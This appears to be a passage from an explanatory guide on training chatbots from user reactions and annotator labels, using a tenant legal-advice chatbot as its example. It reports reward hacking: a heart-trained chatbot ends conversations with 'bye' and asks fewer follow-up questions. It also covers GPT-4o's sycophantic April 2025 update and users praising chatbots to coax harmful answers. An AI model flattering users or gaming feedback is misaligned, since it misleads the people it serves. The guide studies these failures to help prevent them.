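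People seem to think of punishment in a similar way. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but causes the offender no loss to work as well as one that imposes a loss. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built learning algorithms on this idea. Their algorithms interpret feedback according to the trainer's teaching strategy, because some trainers also communicate by staying silent.

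The dog's loop can't arise in quite the same form when developers reward a chatbot for one answer at a time. It could arise if a developer added up the thanks in a whole conversation, because the chatbot would then get more reward for solving the tenant's problem over five answers than in one. The dog trainers also knew they were teaching, while a chatbot user who taps a heart may not be thinking about changing the chatbot's behaviour.

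### Training a chatbot to win hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta chose hearts over other reactions partly because hearts were linked to users returning. Among new users, a 10-point higher share of hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people can return to a chatbot that serves them badly.

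The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of messages with hearts in this dataset from 0.1% to 10% so that the model had enough examples of them. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

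They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart score. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
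| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller increase could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 187 hearts per million. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

According to the paper's introduction, the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both scores fell. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so the table shows users' clicks and annotators' judgements diverging as the weight on clicks increases.

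The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight learned to end conversations that weren't over, and once repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This could seriously hurt the tenant, because a chatbot that doesn't ask when the tenancy ended can't work out the deadline.

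Other effects were milder. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where hearts had also been most common in the training data.

Users rarely reward even justified refusals, so the heart model sometimes gave them low scores. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data helped only slightly, so the researchers kept those examples and relied on the separate safety score to compensate.

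### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on users' reactions is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses favoured pleasing users over honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

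The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

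The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but this is not proven, since OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without it. OpenAI's two accounts also differ in emphasis. The earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs data as a normal part of shaping its models and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account describes an additional reward introduced with this update.

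Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward, and called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI defends the signal by saying that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. That is a reasonable argument for using complaints to find faults, but it doesn't show that a thumbs up indicates quality.

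OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

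The live test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it partly measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn. The company's live tests look at thumbs up and thumbs down, users' choices between two answers, and usage patterns.

OpenAI watched reactions for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

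OpenAI then promised several changes to its reviews:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when live tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

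OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. This addresses a weakness of clicks, since a tenant who is delighted with an answer today may regret it when the deadline passes. OpenAI wrote both accounts within about a week of the withdrawal, too early to know whether the new process would work.

### Reactions that users write

Users also react in their next message, often without meaning to give feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such messages in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users mostly came to compare chatbots, while WildChat users had free access to GPT models and used them for everyday tasks. In 30 of 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, the user's second message contained feedback. Praise was rare, but the paper's broad definition of feedback also includes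 pointing out an error, rephrasing a request and asking for missing information.

The meaning of praise also differed between datasets. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better written than average. In LMSYS they were worse, and many came from users who were trying to get the chatbot to produce something harmful and praised it to encourage it further. Training on all the praise from LMSYS would therefore reward some of the answers that safety training is meant to prevent.

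Liu and colleagues tried two ways of learning from these messages. The first makes praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. In the second, a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, reads the complaint and writes a better answer, which a small model learns to imitate. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer the same requests without seeing the complaint, and answer randomly chosen requests.

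The table shows the results for two small models trained on WildChat. MT-Bench uses short questions, while WildBench uses longer, more complex ones. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna / Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| More of what users praised, less of what they criticised | 6.15 / 5.08 | 24.3 / 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
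| New answers to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

Showing the complaint gave the best results on short questions but made them much worse on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in long requests, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Much of the improvement in the table comes from imitating a stronger model, which needs no user feedback.

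These results may understate how useful users' messages are, because the researchers had to rely on an automatic detector to find the feedback. Judged against their own labels on full conversations, the detector found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A better detector might have produced better training data, but it would not have solved the problem of users praising harmful answers.

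Reactions are easier to use when people know what they are rating. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) had non-experts teach robots by typing messages to a language model that wrote the robots' code. The non-experts rated each response "good" if it correctly followed their latest correction, even if the robot hadn't finished the task. At the end, they separately recorded whether the task had succeeded. Developers can then tell a helpful step from a finished task, which is hard when praise could mean either.

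After the researchers trained the model on these teaching sessions, the average number of corrections it needed per task fell from 2.4 to 1.9, and people succeeded more often at teaching it new tasks. The model improved by learning to predict how whole sessions would unfold, so these results aren't evidence that the definition of "good" caused the improvement.

### How emotion changes the next answer

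Praise and anger can also affect a chatbot's replies within a conversation, without changing the model itself as training does. Three recent papers measure how models react to emotional messages, but none of them shows what training on such messages would do.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, had people use GPT-4o to write a toy company's public response to health complaints. Participants then asked twice for improvements, in a neutral tone or while expressing praise, anger or blame. Four raters who did not know the tone scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.84 for neutral messages, 3.70 for praise, 3.53 for anger and 3.32 for blame. The difference from neutral was statistically significant for praise and anger, but not for blame.

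Participants wrote their own messages, so those who praised or scolded may also have explained more clearly what they wanted. The researchers controlled for message length but not for specificity. They also excluded 64 of 200 participants for not following instructions, and the analysis covers 131 people. The scores measure improvement on a first draft, so they don't show which group ended up with the best text.

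After working with ChatGPT, participants in the same experiment replied by email to an imaginary subordinate who had overlooked a required testing step in a product release. Those who had blamed the chatbot wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it. Requesters whose reviewers often scold a model may want to check how those reviewers then write to annotators.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*. They added joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure remarks to factual questions for GPT-4o mini, and accuracy changed by between −0.1% and +2.2%. Accuracy without the remarks varied from 89% to 93% across the comparisons, so even the largest change could be noise. The researchers ran no significance tests.

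Joyful and encouraging remarks written by GPT-4o mini made the model's feedback on arguments, mathematics and poems more positive, which the researchers interpret as sycophancy. Remarks written by people had no such consistent effect. GPT-4o mini also judged which feedback was more positive, so the result may reflect its own biases.

The two experiments are compatible. One measured revisions of a public statement, which can always be improved, and the other measured answers to factual questions, which the model mostly got right anyway. Neither gives users much reason to use emotional wording instead of saying what needs to change.

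Repeated rejection can have a stronger effect. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer. Another AI model scored each response from 0 to 10 for expressed distress. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 in the first response to 5.5 in the eighth, and some responses became apologies and pleas to stop. Google's Gemini models also expressed elevated distress, but models from other companies rarely did.

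Even a civil rejection such as "No, that's not right" was enough to raise Gemma's distress. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue" or "Okay", average distress on the same impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7, so the impossible task alone did not produce the rise. Seeing its own failures also mattered, since Gemma's distress rose much less when the researchers hid its earlier answers. They did not test rejections that explained the mistake, so it is unknown whether specific corrections would have led to less distress.

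Soligo and colleagues leave open whether these expressions reflect anything like an internal state. They also trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and distressed answers, which cut its share of highly distressed responses from 35% to 0.3% without lowering its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. The researchers chose those pairs for calmness, and training on users' rejections instead might have had a quite different effect.

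### Turning reactions into usable data

A developer who wants to learn from users' reactions should first ask the reasons for them. After a thumbs down, the tenant chatbot could offer the options "a fact is wrong", "it didn't answer my question", "it was hard to follow" and "it wasn't what I hoped to hear". After a thumbs up, it could ask whether the answer was useful, clear or kind. It could also ask some users two weeks later whether the advice worked. Fewer people will answer these questions than click a thumb, but each answer will give the developer more information.

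Written reactions need someone to separate the tone from the correction. The table shows how this might work for four messages from tenants.

| Message | Tone | What to check | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Useless! You said 30 days and it's 14." | Angry | The deadline | A factual error, if the legal summary confirms it |
| "Thank you, you're a lifesaver." | Grateful | Whether the answer was correct | Nothing about accuracy until someone checks |
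| "Great, now what do I write to him?" | Pleased | Whether the tenant had to ask for a necessary step | Perhaps an incomplete answer |
| "Why can't you just say I'll win?" | Frustrated | Whether the outcome really is uncertain | No fault, if the answer described the uncertainty correctly |

Training directly on the tone would punish the honest answer in the last row and could reward a false one in the second.

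The next step is to check how well the clicks predict whether an answer is correct. Suppose the two housing lawyers from the pilot judge 100 answers with a thumbs up, 100 with a thumbs down and 100 with no reaction, without seeing which is which. They find that 84 of the answers with a thumbs up are correct, compared with 55 of those with a thumbs down and 82 of those with no reaction. In this example, a thumbs down is a good way to find errors, but answers with a thumbs up are barely more accurate than those with no reaction, which serve as the baseline. The developer should send the answers with a thumbs down to annotators or lawyers and train on their judgements.

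If reactions are included in the reward, their weight should be small, and the developer should try several weights, as Meta did. Han and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, counting the reaction score only for answers that are already helpful. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for predicted reaction, while answer B scores 0.4 and 0.9. Adding the two scores puts B ahead, 1.3 to 1.1. If reactions count only when quality is at least 0.7, B's total falls to 0.4 and A's stays at 1.1. This works only if errors such as a wrong deadline lower the quality score, so that score has to come from people who could check for them.

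Before release, the developer should test for flattery directly. It can ask the current and new chatbots the same 200 legal questions twice, once as a tenant who is sure the landlord is wrong and once as a tenant who is sure the landlord is right. The facts are the same, so the legal conclusion should be too. If the current chatbot changes its conclusion on 6 questions and the new one on 19, the new version has probably become more sycophantic, even if it gets more positive feedback from users. The developer can also use angry and grateful versions of the questions to test whether tone has a similar effect.

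The developer should decide in advance how large an increase would stop the release. It should also have lawyers review a random sample of answers from the live test, so that the final decision doesn't rest on the same clicks that trained the model.

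## Reading disagreement and training the reward model

A few lawyers can check a sample of the tenant chatbot's answers, but a reward model needs thousands of comparisons, and annotators will disagree about many of them. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes, some from a vague question or instruction, and some from annotators wanting different things. The Bradley-Terry formula turns all of it into score differences without distinguishing between these causes.

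### How the two kinds of error change the reward

Suppose 90% of careful annotators prefer answer A, the short and correct one, to the longer answer B. The score gap should then be ln 9, or about 2.2. If 30% of the labels are random, half of those still favour A, so A's share of the choices is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

and the gap shrinks to ln(0.78 / 0.22), or about 1.27. A still wins, but by less.

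Now suppose nobody is careless, but 40% of annotators read "helpful" as "long" and prefer B 90% of the time. A's share is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

and the gap falls to about 0.32. If these annotators make up 60% of the pool, A's share is 0.42 and the gap becomes −0.32, so the reward model favours the answer with the false deadline. Random labels can shrink the gap towards zero, but they can't reverse it.

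Collecting more labels helps only against random errors. When 30% of labels are random, the majority of five annotators picks A about 93% of the time, and the majority of 101 almost always does. When 60% of the pool misreads the instruction, the majority of five picks A 35% of the time, and the majority of 101 picks it about 5% of the time.

| Annotators | Choices for A | Score gap | Two annotators agree | One annotator repeats a choice |
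|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 82% |
| 30% of everyone's labels random | 78% | 1.27 | 66% | 66% |
| 40% read "helpful" as "long" | 58% | 0.32 | 51% | 82% |
| 60% read "helpful" as "long" | 42% | −0.32 | 51% | 82% |

A requester can tell the two problems apart using the last two columns, which assume that annotators decide afresh each time with the same odds. Agreement of 51% looks like coin-tossing, but each annotator in the last two rows is as consistent as a careful one, so the instructions are probably at fault.

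Even when A still scores higher than B, a small gap can be a problem because the reward model's other errors can reverse the ranking. If the model also overrates long answers by half a point and only B is long, A still scores higher with a gap of 1.27 but scores lower with a gap of 0.32.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs in one simulated task and 55% in another. Both tasks involved a robot hand handling a pen. Guessing would contradict the reward in about 50% of pairs, so people may have judged the movements by something the reward did not measure, although the paper calls the contradictions noise.

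### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators picked different winners, unless everyone reported only ties or slight preferences. Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

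To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes. Three of the researchers then checked the list on 50 more pairs from each dataset. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause | What differed | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which reasonable reading the answer chose | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail it gave | 38% | 44% |
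| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader had to know already | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One answer described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. An annotator can't say which is better without guessing what the user wanted. In another pair, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long.

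Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. In their evidence, errors are seldom the obvious cause, but the researchers assigned the causes themselves. A careless choice between a long and a short answer looks the same as a preference about length. Verbosity is also only partly a matter of taste. If a requester has a standard for length but never stated it, those disagreements result from incomplete instructions.

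People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better", because "slightly better" judgements were too unstable. Requesters need to know how often people repeat their own judgements before treating disagreement between two people as a clash of values.

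### How standard reward models score contested pairs

Developers usually reduce several labels to one majority label before training, which hides any disagreement among annotators. If three of four annotators choose A and the training data includes all four labels, the penalty for that pair is lowest when the gap between the two responses' reward scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. With a single majority label, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would if all four had chosen A.

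On MultiPref, even the majority label can be arbitrary. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the "expert" label depends on a tie-breaking rule for about half of the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs of answers. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, scored pairs that annotators strongly disagreed about more like pairs they agreed on than like ties. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie.

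Training on every label instead of the majority label made Bradley-Terry models less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability for the favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But it didn't help the models recognise which pairs people disagreed about, probably because a single score for each answer can't represent disagreement separately.

### Predicting a spread of scores

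A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives every answer a mean μ, which says how good people find it on average, and a standard deviation σ, which says how much their views vary. The difference between two answers then also has a mean and a spread:

mean = μA − μB

spread = √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

Here ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers similarly. Zhang and colleagues count a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences match the annotators' labels.

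Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 76% of people prefer A, 2% prefer B and the rest see a tie. If both are 2, it predicts 57% for A and 30% for B. An ordinary reward model would give A the same one-point lead in both cases.

The researchers measured how well a reward model spots contested pairs using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For standard models, the researchers treated a small gap between a pair's two scores as a sign of disagreement.

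| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The best distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. The version with a mean and a spread did this without losing accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred. An AUROC of 0.648 means that the model ranks the wrong pair as more contested about 35% of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing pairs for a person to review, but not for deleting pairs automatically.

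The researchers applied this to WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI model judges answers to real users' requests. They ranked its prompts by predicted disagreement and read the top 50. In 21, models differed over whether to comply or refuse, and in eight the prompt was underspecified. In six of those eight, one chatbot asked the user to clarify, and the AI judge marked it down in five. A tenant chatbot that asks when the tenancy ended could lose points in the same way.

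*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also trains reward models to predict a mean and a spread, using the disagreement recorded in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two newer datasets. None of these experiments shows that users prefer a chatbot trained with such a reward model.

### How training adds up different preferences

A reward model has to combine annotators' preferences even if nobody has chosen a rule for it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule that standard training applies. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, the day of the week, or how the annotator read the word "helpful".

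The Bradley-Terry model provably ranks answers by their Borda count when data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

Suppose the tenant's question has three correct answers. A is three sentences long, B adds a sample letter to the landlord, and C adds the letter and a page of legal history. Sixty percent of annotators want brevity and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% want the letter above all and rank them B, C, A.

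| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators like A best. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these shares puts B about 0.3 ahead of A, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

B is a defensible compromise, since it is everybody's first or second choice. The influence of C is harder to defend, because A would have won with 60% if the developer had never included C. The brevity group could also change the result by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40% and make A the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

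The rule also ignores how much is at stake for each person. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for each of 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for each of the other 20%, the average effect is −0.8 + 2 = +1.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour answers that omit the grant, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

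The researchers also proved that no method that sees only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. Ratings can, at least in theory, if people use the scale to express how much they care, but the researchers warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences has its own dangers. When the hidden differences amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer, standard training does rank answers by their average benefit.

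The researchers showed the effect on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of labels has no information about which instruction produced which label. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on the helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

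A distributional model that judged each answer by the lowest 1% of its predicted scores preferred harmful answers 13.4% of the time, less often than the standard model. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, two percentage points below the standard model's. Without this rule, it preferred harmful answers 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model, so predicting a spread of scores is useful only if the developer acts on it. Where possible, recording which instruction each annotator followed would be simpler.

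### How much noise reward models tolerate

Most experiments on noise replace annotators with a trusted reward model and corrupt its choices. This lets researchers control the error rate exactly, but the errors rarely include a bias that many people share.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports one of the more thorough experiments, though its model is now old. It trained a small language model with direct preference optimisation on summaries and dialogue. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly when 45% of labels were wrong, but made it worse when the labels were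 completely random.

These rates are the share of labels that are wrong. In the first calculation above, 30% of labels were random but only half of those were wrong, so the error rate was 15%. Gao and colleagues found fairly mild losses at error rates in that range.

They also tried keeping only pairs with a clear winner. When errors fell mostly on close pairs, as people's errors often do, this helped at every noise rate, even though it discarded more than half of the data. When errors fell on pairs at random, it didn't help, because the remaining pairs were just as noisy. The researchers used the trusted reward model itself to measure how clear each winner was. No developer has that model in a real project, so the practical benefit is probably smaller.

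Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trained reward models on 40,000 simulated comparisons, with 5% to 38% of the labels wrong, and tested each model by having it choose the best of 500 answers. Bradley-Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, performance fell less with a simpler method, which learns to predict from each answer alone whether it won or lost its comparison.

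Choosing which answers to compare can also reduce errors. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, two random answers to the same prompt were often so close in quality that the reward model learned little from labels on them. Comparing answers to different prompts gave better results. Their simulated annotators could do this easily, but a person comparing an answer about deposits with one about evictions would need to understand two legal questions to make one choice. It may be more practical to show people answers to the same question that differ more.

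Newer tests confirm that noise can be hard to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of HH-RLHF. With 10% of labels swapped, one reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it was still above 61%. But the average gap between its scores for the two answers shrank steadily. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. Swapping 30% of labels reduces a 90% preference to 66% and the score gap from 2.2 to about 0.66, but the same answer still scores higher. A developer who monitors only accuracy will notice the damage late.

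In the same experiments, a reward model trained only on noise ranked answers by length rather than scoring them at random. When labels contain no information, the model's scores reflect biases from other sources. Training a chatbot on that reward would make its answers longer or shorter without any basis in the feedback.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench with clean labels, 75.7% when half of the labels were random, and 53.2% when all were. With systematic shifts in the graded labels, scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, so systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones. They do the most harm when they change which answer is rated higher.

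### Finding doubtful labels in real data

Real datasets don't show which labels are wrong, and estimates of the error rate vary with the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise at 39% in HH-RLHF and 3.6% in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. The paper also points out that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so an average error rate for a whole dataset can be misleading.

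*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF by examining a reward model before and after training on them. The model's agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. After training, it scored the answer people had rejected higher in the remaining 26% of pairs, including 8% of all pairs that it had ranked correctly before training.

Ambiguous pairs seem to be part of the reason. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs its labels favoured neither answer. When they did favour one, they matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that it ranked wrongly both times.

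One explanation is that many of those human labels are wrong. Another is that the two AI models share preferences that the annotators did not have. Revel and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to the models' initial training data. They found that tone could skew the reward model's scores. When another AI model reworded a sample of the answers without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels dropped by three points, mainly because some answers had become more or less positive in tone.

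In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had earlier used reward models to sort the same dataset. They trained ten models on the same comparisons in different orders, then averaged the models' score gaps between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. For about a quarter of pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the label. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The answer labeled as preferred was "That's a tough one", while the rejected answer gave a paragraph of sensible advice.

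A new reward model trained on only the lowest 20% of pairs did worse than chance, and one trained on the next 20% learned almost nothing. Reversing the most doubtful labels and softening others made both groups more useful. If a softened label gives A a 0.6 probability of winning instead of 1, training pushes the two scores only about 0.4 apart.

This method works well against scattered mistakes, but it could make a shared misreading worse. If 60% of annotators think "helpful" means "long", all ten reward models will learn that too. The labels these models flag as wrong will include many correct ones from careful annotators, and reversing those would remove the only evidence of the misreading. A developer needs some labels from outside the pool, such as the housing lawyers' verdicts. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes a way to use a few such clean labels to correct a reward model trained on many noisy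 ones.

### Whether the trained model gets worse

Few experiments trace how a fault in the reward model affects people's judgements of the finished chatbot. An earlier one, in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested whether reward models respond correctly to small but important changes in a question. For example, a consistent reward model should score "Random Access Memory" higher as an answer to a question about what RAM stands for than to one about what ROM stands for. Standard models did little better than chance on such tests, while people were right about 82% of the time.

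The researchers then trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with one trained on such pairs. On 500 technical and general questions from the website Stack Exchange, people preferred the second chatbot's answer in 42.2% of cases and the first's in 31.1%. The second averaged 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for the first. Factual accuracy was nearly the same, at 50.0% and 49.1%.

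So a fault in the reward did reach users, although accuracy on held-out comparisons had barely differed between the reward models. The experiment doesn't show that unclear feedback caused the inconsistency. The better reward model was also trained on extra examples of a special kind, which may have helped in other ways.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied training in which a computer checks a model's answers against reference answers. Wrong reference answers reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, and the loss was measurable once 20% to 30% of them were wrong. When half were wrong, none of the improved training algorithms the researchers tried made up for the damage. Preference data may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to rely on improved algorithms to compensate for bad data.

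### Repairing prompts before anyone labels

When the user's question is the source of the disagreement, the developer can fix it before generating any answers. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, tested this on 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Their method works in a loop:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores both.
2. If the lower score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether anyone could answer it, and explains what is wrong.
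3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using those comments, and the chatbot answers again.
4. After at most three rounds, the reward model picks the better answer, and the pair enters the training data.

A chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3 8B won 47.8% of comparisons on MT-Bench after training on the repaired data, up from 39.7% with the original data. Removing weak prompts instead of repairing them gave 34.1%, and paraphrasing prompts without a diagnosis gave 33.8%. On AlpacaEval, another test, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 11.9% to 18.8%.

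The gains were less consistent in other tests. For a second chatbot, the MT-Bench win rate rose but the average score fell slightly. When the chatbot produced new training data as it learned, repairing prompts helped in some versions and made no difference or did slight harm in others. People who compared the prompts found that 88.4% of the repaired ones kept the original intent, while the rest had become different tasks.

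The experiments show that clearer prompts produce more informative pairs for a reward model to judge. Clearer prompts would probably also help annotators, but Lee and colleagues did not test that, since no person labelled the answers. Repairing prompts also has a drawback, because tenants will still ask vague questions and a chatbot trained only on clear ones never learns to ask what they mean. The developer should keep some vague prompts and tell annotators to reward a good clarifying question.

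### Deciding what to do with a contested pair

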